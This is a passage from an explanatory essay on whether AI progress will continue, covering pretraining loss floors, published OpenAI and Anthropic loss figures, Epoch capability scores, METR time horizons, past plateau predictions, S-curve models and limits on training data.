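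The constants also hold for only one way of training. Better algorithms or cleaner data can lower *A* and *B*, and lowering both by a tenth gains as much as using eight times the compute (at a power of −0.05) or twice the compute (at −0.15). McCandlish, who later co-founded Anthropic, has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 each took fewer than 10²⁶ calculations to train, and many took far fewer, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. In the same report, Kaplan explains that algorithms have improved so fast that total training compute is now a much worse guide to ability than loss is. A scaling law with fixed constants is therefore a poor forecast of how loss will change over the years. Better algorithms can't lower the floor, however, because it is a property of the text.

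### OpenAI's loss figures

AI companies usually keep their models' losses secret, since competitors could use them to judge how good a company's methods are. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 as part of a proposal that AI companies agree on shared limits. The figures measure how well each model predicts a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code after pretraining alone. Pachocki calls the measure log-perplexity, another name for loss.

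The table also includes the loss that 机器之心 reports for an unreleased model from November. The typical probability is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next. The calculation assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability | Ability that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37 percent | Fluent conversation |
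| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40 percent | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| The model that began solving open mathematics problems | About 0.76 | 47 percent | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48 percent | – |
| Models still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50 to 51 percent | New abilities, which he can't name |

The typical probability rose by only ten percentage points between a chatbot and a model that solves open mathematical problems. Pachocki attributes the later abilities to lower loss, though he stresses that nobody could have predicted which ability would appear at which probability. This makes his forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 hard to test, since almost any new model can do something that earlier ones couldn't. Zvi Mowshowitz questions how much of the link between loss and ability is causal. Everything about these models was improving at once, so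 loss and mathematical ability would have moved together even if neither had much effect on the other.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI testing group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll, reports that other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times. Pachocki attributes most of the acceleration to long-term investment in research and compute, and a smaller part to AI doing the work.

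Wherever the floor is, loss can't keep falling by 0.156 a year for five years. Starting from 0.732, it would reach zero before then, which would mean predicting every token of the code with certainty.

In 2025, though, someone could easily have placed the floor too high. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a loss of 0.904, hardly better than GPT-4 a year earlier. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, saw growing evidence that pretraining "may be hitting a wall". Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* similarly noted that OpenAI had scaled up pretraining another tenfold for GPT-4.5 and then quietly retired the model.

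The research firm SemiAnalysis gives a more ordinary reason for the flat stretch. OpenAI had problems with pretraining, and for 18 months it built its flagship models, including o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, on the pretrained version of GPT-4o. A company that keeps reusing one pretrained model will report nearly the same loss each time. Loss fell below 0.8 in 2026, after OpenAI fixed the problems. The stall was temporary, and an estimate of 0.9 for the floor would have been at least 0.17 too high.

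### Whether the sudden fall is real

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz, who reports this, doubts it but accepts it is possible, and adds that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. A small sample distorts a comparison between models less than it distorts a single model's score, because every model predicts the same code, so an unusually easy sample lowers all their losses. The small sample would matter more if recent models happened to be good at this particular code.

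A change in how OpenAI divides text into tokens could also change the curve's shape. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one scheme and GPT-4o another, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the graph may not correct for the switch. Suppose a model's errors on a passage add up to 225. If the passage has 250 tokens, the loss per token is 0.90. A scheme with longer tokens might divide the same passage into 225 tokens, raising the loss to 1.00 even though the model predicts the passage just as well. An uncorrected switch to longer tokens would have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the flat stretch look flatter. It wouldn't explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed schemes again.

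The choice of test text may matter more. Pachocki warns in a footnote that success at predicting code is a poor guide to the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, because of what OpenAI trained them on. For recent models, the same test could overstate general progress. If OpenAI has been training them on a larger share of code, they would predict code much better without improving as much at anything else.

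Anthropic's losses offer a partial check. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), a reply to Pachocki by Anthropic's chief science officer, published the loss curve of the Claude models on 4 December. METR's researchers think Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, though the speedup is less clear than OpenAI's. They suggest this is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in earlier years, while OpenAI's was nearly flat.

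The values that 机器之心 lists support the qualifier "less clearly". Claude's loss fell from 0.313 in March 2023 to 0.279 in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It then fell by about 0.025 a year to 0.250 in April 2026, and by about 0.022 a year to 0.237 with Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. Released models therefore show hardly any acceleration in 2026. Using Anthropic's best unreleased model, at 0.225 in November, would raise the last rate to about 0.043 a year, but this compares an unreleased model with a released one. The fall in OpenAI's loss is probably real, and its sevenfold acceleration is probably due in large part to how little pretraining progress the company had made before.

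Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their heights. Claude's loss of 0.237 doesn't mean that it predicts text three times as well as an OpenAI model with a loss of 0.76.

Microsoft made a direct comparison by testing its pretrained model, MAI-2 Base, on OpenAI's sample, with OpenAI's permission. The model scored 0.819, which Microsoft describes as in the same range as the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies divide text into tokens in the same way. For companies that divide it differently, Microsoft's AI chief Mustafa Suleyman suggests measuring the error per byte instead of per token. In the example with the two token schemes, a 1,000-byte passage would score 0.325 bits per byte under either one. Companies would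 still need a shared test text, but any text they publish can end up in somebody's training data.

Even the shapes of the loss curves are hard to compare, because the two companies' tests may have different floors. Since GPT-3.5 and Claude 1, OpenAI's loss has fallen by 26 percent and Anthropic's by 28 percent, counting unreleased models. These declines are similar, but if the floor were 0.60 on OpenAI's test and 0.10 on Anthropic's, OpenAI would have removed 66 percent of the loss it could remove and Anthropic only 41 percent.

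### How much loss is left to remove

Pachocki says that OpenAI doesn't know the floor for its own test. The floor can't be higher than a loss that some model has already achieved, so the unreleased model's score shows that the floor is at most 0.732. The score doesn't show how much lower the floor might be.

The table gives the share of GPT-3.5's removable loss that OpenAI has eliminated at each stage, for two possible floors.

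| Loss | Share removed if the floor is 0.60 | Share removed if the floor is 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 21 percent | 12 percent |
| 0.76 (first model to solve open mathematics problems) | 59 percent | 33 percent |
| 0.732 (unreleased model) | 66 percent | 37 percent |
| 0.69 (middle of Pachocki's range) | 77 percent | 43 percent |

At a loss of 0.76, pretraining is well past halfway to the floor if the floor is 0.60, but only a third of the way if it is 0.30. Reducing the loss to 0.69 would remove 44 percent of what remains above the higher floor, but only 15 percent of what remains above the lower one. With the 2022 exponents and no better algorithms, that reduction would take about 40 times as much compute if the floor is 0.60 and about three times as much if it is 0.30. If compute grows fourfold a year, the 40-fold increase would take more than two and a half years and the threefold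 increase about nine months.

OpenAI could estimate the floor by training a series of smaller models and extending the curve, as Hoffmann and colleagues did. The refit of their data suggests how uncertain that estimate would be. The uncertainty should shrink as models approach the floor, because researchers won't have to extend the curve as far, so they are likely to know the floor well only when they have nearly reached it.

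### Why a loss floor is not a capability ceiling

Loss is an average over all tokens, and most of them have little to do with whether a model can solve a hard problem. Suppose one token in 10,000 is a decisive step, such as the idea that makes a proof work, and a better model raises the probability of the right step from 0.01 to 0.9. The error on that token falls by 4.5, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045. This change would be invisible on OpenAI's graph, where the fall from GPT-4 to 0.76 was more than 300 times as large. But the chance of completing a proof that needs three such steps would rise from one in a million to 73 percent.

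A model could reduce its loss by the same 0.00045 through a much less interesting improvement, such as raising the probability of one token in a hundred from 0.50 to 0.523, perhaps by guessing programmers' favourite variable names slightly better. We can't tell from the loss alone which kind of improvement has taken place.

Pachocki expects progress in loss to appear to slow near the floor, while each small reduction brings a larger gain in intelligence. This is plausible if models learn common patterns early and difficult reasoning last. A removable loss of 0.01 could contain 22 separate improvements like the one in the proof example. But the last of the removable loss could instead be largely trivia, such as facts too rare to be worth learning, and nobody has come close enough to a floor to find out. If he is right, loss also becomes a less useful measure of progress near the floor, because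 a nearly flat curve could accompany either rapid gains in intelligence or almost none.

Small differences in accuracy per step become large differences over a long task. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time completes a 100-step task 37 percent of the time, while one that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time completes it 90 percent of the time. Much of that gain can come from learning to notice and correct mistakes, which doesn't require predicting other people's text any better.

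A model can become more capable while getting worse at prediction. In 2017 DeepMind compared two versions of a Go program. One learned to predict the moves of human professionals, and the other, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself. AlphaGo Zero was worse at predicting the professionals' moves, but it beat the other version within a day of training. The randomness in human play set a floor for the first version's prediction error, but that floor did not limit how well AlphaGo Zero could play.

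### Equal loss and unequal ability

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps researchers forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning. To show how much this matters, he compared the losses with scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview distinguishes this "internal fork" from Epoch AI's public ranking.

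机器之心 and IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, another Chinese report, give his figures. Each company's losses are comparable only with its own.

| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
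| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. If SemiAnalysis is right that OpenAI built both on the same pretrained model, the comparison is close to a controlled experiment, because pretraining stayed fixed while the later training changed. Similarly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores about 10 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same loss.

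Loss may still matter. GPT-4.5 has a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scores 10 points higher, and neither model had the heavy reasoning training that OpenAI gave o1 and o3. This comparison is about the best available measure of what better pretraining achieved without that later stage. The highest-scoring models in the table also have the lowest losses for their company, but they had much more reinforcement learning too.

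Pachocki had already conceded much of this. His list of the measure's weaknesses includes that chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, greatly increases capability without reducing loss. He and Kaplan agree on the numbers but disagree about how much weight to give them. Pachocki treats pretraining as the source of a model's intelligence and the later stages as ways of drawing it out. If so, reinforcement learning would be limited by what pretraining had supplied, and a loss floor would eventually limit capability too. The 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 could reflect ability that GPT-4o already had but didn't use, or ability that reinforcement learning created. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

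Kaplan adds that developers could make a model's loss look worse at almost no commercial cost. For example, they could change how quickly the model's updates shrink at the end of pretraining, or add another training goal, and then recover the lost performance through reinforcement learning. He raises this as a problem for shared limits, but it also weakens loss as a measure of progress, because loss can change without changing what the finished model can do.

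OpenAI's loss began falling much faster in early 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index changed pace at that time. Techkoll reports that on 5 December METR researchers proposed, to explain this, that models differ in how well they use long outputs. Loss measures one prediction at a time, whereas most benchmarks let a model write at length before it answers. A company can therefore raise its scores by improving single predictions or by teaching its models to use long outputs better, and OpenAI has relied on the two to different degrees at different times.

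This fits an observation by the blogger nostalgebraist in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts started in 2024. OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's did the same about a year later. nostalgebraist suggests that both changes came from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, OpenAI's steady rise on the ECI would conceal a change in the source of its gains, with reinforcement learning supplying most of them while loss was flat and better pretraining adding more in 2026. METR offers its explanation only as a hypothesis. A simpler possibility is that the ECI's units are largely a matter of convention, so there was never a strong reason to expect a given fall in loss to produce a fixed number of points.

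Reinforcement learning may have limits of its own. In 2025 researchers at Meta and several universities used more than 400,000 hours of chip time to study how more of this training affects success rates on test problems. The rates followed S-curves, rising slowly at first, then faster, then levelling off. Some training methods levelled off at higher success rates than others. Engineers could therefore raise this limit by changing the method, but they can't reduce the randomness in a text.

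## What past progress is evidence of

Most people who expect AI to keep improving have seen a graph rise for years and expect it to go on rising, rather than reasoning from scaling laws or the philosophy of science. This inductive argument rests on a long record of improvement and on the failure, so far, of predictions that the improvement would stop. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the best-known graph of AI progress with Moore's law and repeats a suggestion that the AI graph is "holding up the global stock market".

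### The record

On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Epoch AI finds that models without reasoning training had improved by 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dates the acceleration to April 2024.

Progress may have sped up again in late 2026. In November, Epoch AI's newsletter reported a score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. The trend line fitted to record-setting models released up to June reaches about 168 at that date, so the model was roughly five months ahead of the trend. Its score was at the top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the next record-setting model. One or two scores at the edge of a range don't establish a new trend, but METR's study of Anthropic's internal data, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026),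 also suggests a speedup.

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. It pays skilled people to do software tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which METR estimates, from a fitted curve, that the model succeeds half the time. The model usually finishes much faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

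The table's rounded horizons come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), except for GPT-6 Astra, where the source is *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
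| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a work week |

Faisal reports that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. If it had kept doubling every seven months from the 110 minutes METR first measured for OpenAI's o3, it would not have reached a 40-hour work week until late 2027.

The recent figures are very uncertain. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks and few were left that it could fail. METR (2026) had just raised the number of tasks longer than eight hours from 14 to 31, but had timed people on only five of those and estimated the rest. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the larger set as nearly saturated too. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added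 much longer tasks.

Scores on single benchmarks have risen even faster. When FrontierMath came out in November 2024, no model solved more than about 2 percent of its problems, and GPT-6 Astra now scores 98 percent on the hardest tier. In October 2023 the best model fixed about 2 percent of the software faults in the SWE-bench benchmark. Two years later Claude Opus 4.5 fixed 81 percent of those in a cleaned-up version. Some of this speed comes from benchmark design, because designers look for problems that current models narrowly fail to solve, and slightly better models can solve them.

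### Plateaus that people predicted

In December 2019 Jerome Pesenti, then the head of AI at Facebook, told *Wired* that the field would soon hit a wall because of cost. The largest experiments already cost more than a million dollars, the figure was rising tenfold a year, and he thought nobody could afford $100 million or more. OpenAI's chief executive later said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train.

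Pesenti was right that the cost of training could not keep growing tenfold a year. At that rate, a million-dollar training run in 2019 would have meant a $10 billion run by 2023, and no company came near that. But AI kept improving even though the growth in cost slowed.

In March 2022, the psychologist Gary Marcus argued in an essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", that scaling laws were only observations and might stop holding. He also argued that larger networks would stay unreliable unless engineers combined them with explicit rules and logic. GPT-4 came out a year later. In May 2026, Marcus complained in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that people still misread the essay, which he said was about "the limits of pure scaling".

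In late 2024 several news organisations reported that OpenAI's next big model was a smaller improvement than its staff had hoped. That December Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told a conference that pretraining as people knew it would end, because there is only one internet to train on. OpenAI released the model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people took it as proof that the gains from pretraining were over.

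Epoch AI's data suggest otherwise. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the ECI, two points above the trend for models without reasoning training, though it is one of the ten models that define that trend and so pulls the line up a little. It looked poor because o1, which had reasoning training, had scored 142.7 two months earlier.

GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025 for a related reason. It scored 24 points more than GPT-4, but OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in the meantime, and it scored only three points more than o3. GPT-5's score of 150.0 was almost exactly on the trend line. The 24-point gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took 29 months, and the next 24 points took 15 months.

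These failures don't show that the next prediction of a plateau will also be wrong. In the 1940s some engineers doubted that aeroplanes could fly faster than sound. A pilot did it in 1947, and speed records kept rising until 1976, when an American spy plane reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour. No crewed jet has officially beaten that record in the 50 years since. The engineers' mistake about the sound barrier was no reason to expect faster jets after 1976.

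The failures do discredit particular arguments. Anyone who now says that AI will stall because training costs too much, or because a new model seems unimpressive, is using an argument that has already failed at least once, and should explain what has changed.

### One method or the whole field

Today's best-known sceptics mostly predict that one method will stop working. Sutskever said in a November 2025 interview that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling, when a company could reliably get a better model by adding data and compute. He thinks this method is nearing its limit and that AI has returned to an "age of research", with much bigger computers than last time. His main evidence is that models generalise far worse than people do and need many more examples to learn a skill. Yet he expects researchers to build a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. If he is right,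 a stall becomes more likely because progress depends on someone having the right idea, but he does not predict a limit to progress itself.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has a stronger objection to language models. In 2023 he argued that they are bound to fail at long answers because small errors compound over tokens, as they do over the steps of a long task. If each token has a 0.1 percent chance of making the answer irretrievably wrong, a 10,000-token answer has less than a 0.01 percent chance of staying right.

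The growth in time horizons is strong evidence against this argument. Reasoning models regularly write tens of thousands of tokens before they answer, and they often notice a mistake and go back, so they can recover from most errors. LeCun's other argument, that text contains too little about the physical world, has held up better. He says a four-year-old has taken in at least as much data through the eyes as the largest models have from reading. METR's software tasks don't test this argument. In January 2025 he predicted that something better would replace the current kind of language model within three to five years, so his prediction can't be ruled out before 2030.

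Marcus now argues that much of the recent gain came from tools attached to the models, such as programs that run code or check an answer. These tools follow explicit rules, so he counts their success as support for the hybrid systems he has long recommended. François Chollet's ARC test, a set of abstract puzzles from 2019, gives some support to his doubts about pure scaling. GPT-3 scored zero on it in 2020, and GPT-4o scored only about 5 percent in 2024, despite a huge increase in pretraining. Then o3 scored 76 percent that December, largely through reinforcement learning on a neural network. That is still deep learning, so the result fits the claim that pure pretraining is hitting a wall much better than it fits the title of his essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall."

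Even if a sceptic is right that a method will stall, the field will stall only if nobody finds a replacement in time. Ord (2026) distinguishes limits on a method from limits on the field when he lists possible ceilings in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The best possible neural network may be far less intelligent than the best system that the same amount of compute could support, and even the best possible reasoner would have limits, since it would need experiments to learn about the world.

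Optimists also have to assume that new methods will keep replacing old ones as their gains run out, and they have less evidence for this than the graphs appear to provide. The models that have set records on the ECI since 2023 supply more than 20 data points. But if progress continues only because new methods replace old ones, the relevant evidence is the major changes of method, and AI has had perhaps four since 2012: large neural networks for images, the Transformer, pretraining on internet text, and reasoning training.

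One prediction about reasoning training can already be partly tested. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, observed that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, and expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027. A company that uses 1 percent of its compute for reinforcement learning can increase that amount 50-fold without buying more chips, but once the share reaches half, the most it can do without new chips is double it. Since the later stages of training already rival pretraining in compute, much of that easy growth should be gone. Yet time horizons are still growing tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months, so either the slowdown is late or something else has made up for it.

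### Why a trend can't show its own end

Exponential growth in the real world usually turns out to be the beginning of an S-curve. Ord gives the standard equation for one, which can be written as:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

*A* is the level of capability, *K* is its ceiling, and *k* is the rate at which it would grow if there were no ceiling. When *A* is tiny compared with *K*, the bracket is almost 1 and growth is almost exponential. When *A* reaches 1 percent of the ceiling, the bracket is 0.99, so growth is only 1 percent slower than an exponential.

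The table shows how late the warning comes. The last column assumes that capability starts out doubling every 3.6 months, like METR's time horizons.

| Share of the ceiling reached | Slowdown compared with an exponential | Time left until halfway |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.1 percent | 3 years |
| 1 percent | 1 percent | 2 years |
| 10 percent | 10 percent | 11 months |
| 20 percent | 20 percent | 7 months |
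| 50 percent | 50 percent | None |

Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to detect the slowdown in the first few rows. METR's best estimate of the doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, with a range of 107 to 161 days, so growth could be about a fifth slower than the estimate and still be within the range. An S-curve doesn't slow by that much until it reaches 20 percent of its ceiling, about seven months before halfway. After halfway, only one more doubling is possible. A smooth exponential up to today is therefore almost equally good evidence for a ceiling 100 times higher than today's level, a ceiling 10,000 times higher, and no ceiling at all.

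Past progress is still evidence about the near future. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how long something will continue when we know only how long it has lasted. If it has lasted *t* years and we are observing it at a random moment in its life, the chance that it lasts at least *x* more years is *t*/(*t* + *x*). METR's trend began about eight years ago, with GPT-2. Under Gott's rule, it has an 89 percent chance of lasting at least another year, 50 percent for another eight years and 7 percent for another century.

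Nobody should rely on these exact numbers, because people know other things about AI and because the numbers change with the starting date. If the real trend began with reasoning models two years ago, the chance of one more year is only 67 percent. But the general pattern is right. The record supports confidence about next year, much less about the 2040s, and almost none that progress will continue forever. Horgan distrusted forecasts based on a few good centuries of science for the same reason.

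### A model made of two S-curves

Researchers have drawn very different conclusions from the same METR data. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) used METR's horizons for 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025. They first fitted a single S-curve, which put the inflection point, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow, at 6 June 2025, already in the past. METR had tried an S-curve in its original paper and put the inflection point far in the future.

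Their second model separates two technologies. One is the base model, meaning everything except reasoning training, and the other is reasoning. Each follows its own S-curve over time, and they combine like this:

horizon = c₁ × base × (1 + c₂ × reasoning)

The constants c₁ and c₂ set how much each part contributes. Ge and colleagues multiply the parts because reasoning training achieves nothing without a decent base model and adds more to a strong one. In their fit, the base curve's inflection point is in November 2024 and the reasoning curve's is in June 2026.

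Multiplied S-curves can look like one long exponential. Suppose two young technologies each double the horizon every year, so that together they quadruple it. When the first matures, growth falls to twofold a year, and when the second matures, growth stops. Ge and colleagues prove that for any number of evenly spaced S-curves, the growth rate declines as each technology matures, and progress levels off after the last one. To prevent that, new technologies have to arrive about as often as old ones mature. They conclude that anyone who extends METR's line is implicitly predicting more breakthroughs, and that the data can't show whether those will come.

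The two-part model's fit is less impressive than it looks. Its average squared error is 204, against 340 for METR's exponential and 27 for the single S-curve. Ge and colleagues calculate these errors in minutes, so a 20 percent miss adds 900 to the total squared error for a 150-minute horizon but only 0.04 for a one-minute horizon. The score therefore depends almost entirely on the newest few models. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so the two misses would count equally. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison is unfair for this reason and because their model has more adjustable constants.

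Newer models' results count against both of the paper's curves. An S-curve of this kind levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. The best horizons in June 2025 were around 100 minutes, which implies a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes for the single curve. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that METR measured 289 minutes for that model, which Anthropic released in November 2025, before the paper came out. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in the month the paper appeared.

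The two-part model agreed with METR's line until about July 2026 and then flattened. At one doubling every seven months, METR's line would have reached only about six hours by that July, so both forecasts were too low before they diverged. METR later changed its task set, which shifts individual scores by up to about half, too little to explain the difference between six hours and a week.

Ge and colleagues could answer that another breakthrough has arrived since they wrote. One may have, because OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling much faster in 2026. But if every continued rise counts as a new breakthrough, no result could contradict the model. To test it, someone would have to identify the breakthroughs in advance, or at least without looking at the curve. Still, the paper's stated goal was to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, and the failure of its own S-curves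 doesn't make those forecasts less fragile.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rejects S-curves in general, because METR has seen no sign of a slowdown and because an S-curve fitted only to data from its early part can give very different ceilings after small changes in the data. The instability of the fit is a good reason, and it explains how two teams could get such different inflection points. The lack of a slowdown is a weak reason in a long-range forecast, since an S-curve far below its ceiling wouldn't show one either.

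### How the measure shapes the trend

Whether AI is improving "exponentially" depends on the units. Ord's example is chess programs, whose Elo ratings rise by a similar amount each year. People often call this only linear improvement, but the Elo scale is logarithmic, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A program that gains 40 points a year will therefore beat its present version at odds of ten to one after ten years and a hundred to one after twenty. Its odds against a fixed opponent rise exponentially while its rating rises linearly.

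The two main graphs of AI progress are related in much the same way. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80 percent success. At 14 ECI points a year, the time horizon doubles 2.8 times a year, or about once every four months. Nearly the same facts are therefore being presented when someone uses the ECI's straight line to argue for steady progress and when someone uses METR's steep curve to argue for an explosion.

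Treating hours as literal units of ability also gives strange results. Claude Opus 4.6 had twice the time horizon of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. By that measure, AI would have gained as much ability in those two months as in its entire previous history.

Ord also explains how a measure can go to infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Engineers often rate a machine by the average time between failures. If a system has a fixed chance of failing in each hour of work, that chance and the average time between failures compare as follows.

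| Hours completed without failure | Average time between failures |
|---|---|
| 90 percent | 10 hours |
| 99 percent | 100 hours |
| 99.9 percent | 1,000 hours |
| 100 percent | Infinite |

The left-hand column, with gains of 9 points, 0.9 points and 0.1 points, looks like diminishing returns, while the right-hand column looks like explosive growth. METR's time horizon resembles the right-hand column. Ord writes that an infinite time horizon would mean only that a model did the kinds of task in METR's tests with perfect reliability. The model could still be poor at learning on the job or at thinking of anything new, and another model could be far better at harder problems.

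Measured progress also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its task set in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mostly because the same models got different scores. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55 percent, while one GPT-4 version's fell by 57 percent. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and using a computer's screen and mouse. Horizons grew exponentially there too, but from very different levels, and METR expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all paid work.

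Marcus objects that a 50 percent success rate is a low bar, and horizons are indeed much shorter at higher rates. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent success, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent. But the 80 percent horizon has been rising quickly too. Naam puts it at about 4 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026. Marcus's objection is a good reason not to trust a model with a 12-hour job, but it doesn't suggest that progress is slower than METR claims.

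Naam has a more serious objection, based on how models perform at real work inside AI companies. He finds that they succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for impossible requests and broken tools. Horizons extrapolated from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Some of the gap exists because METR's testers are skilled but new to each task, and an expert who knows the code can be up to ten times as fast. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

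OpenAI's figures look better at lower success rates. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, its agents completed 23 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March 2026 and 46 percent in October. On tasks lasting four to eight hours, they improved from 13 to 35 percent. Their October success rate on the longer tasks was higher than their March rate on the shorter ones, so the length of task they could handle at that modest success rate more than doubled in seven months. Both findings can be true if the agents are improving at long tasks more quickly than they are eliminating the failures that spoil short ones, such as misunderstanding what a colleague wanted.

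METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A score of zero isn't much evidence that a task will stay out of reach, since models scored almost nothing on FrontierMath two years before one reached 98 percent. But a computer can check FrontierMath answers, so companies can train models on similar problems by reinforcement learning. Nobody has an equally easy way to check whether a new test is worth running.

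## Whether data, money or physics will stop it

A graph can't show where a trend will end, but people can measure the inputs behind it. Language models need text to learn from, chips to run on, electricity for the chips, and money for all three. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* calls growth in compute the key to AI progress, and compute has grown largely because companies bought more chips and electricity every year. None of these inputs can grow fourfold a year for long. But when an input stops growing, researchers can still learn to do more with the same amount.

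### Text to learn from

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that if training sets kept growing at their recent rate, language models would use up the stock of public human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the middle estimate. They put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, or 510 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be four times higher or lower. They judged that only 10 to 40 percent of web text is good enough to use, but that a model can read good text several times before repetition stops helping. Keeping a fifth of the index and reading it three times, for example, gives about 300 trillion tokens, which matches their estimate of the usable stock. The largest training sets at the time held 10 to 15 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year.

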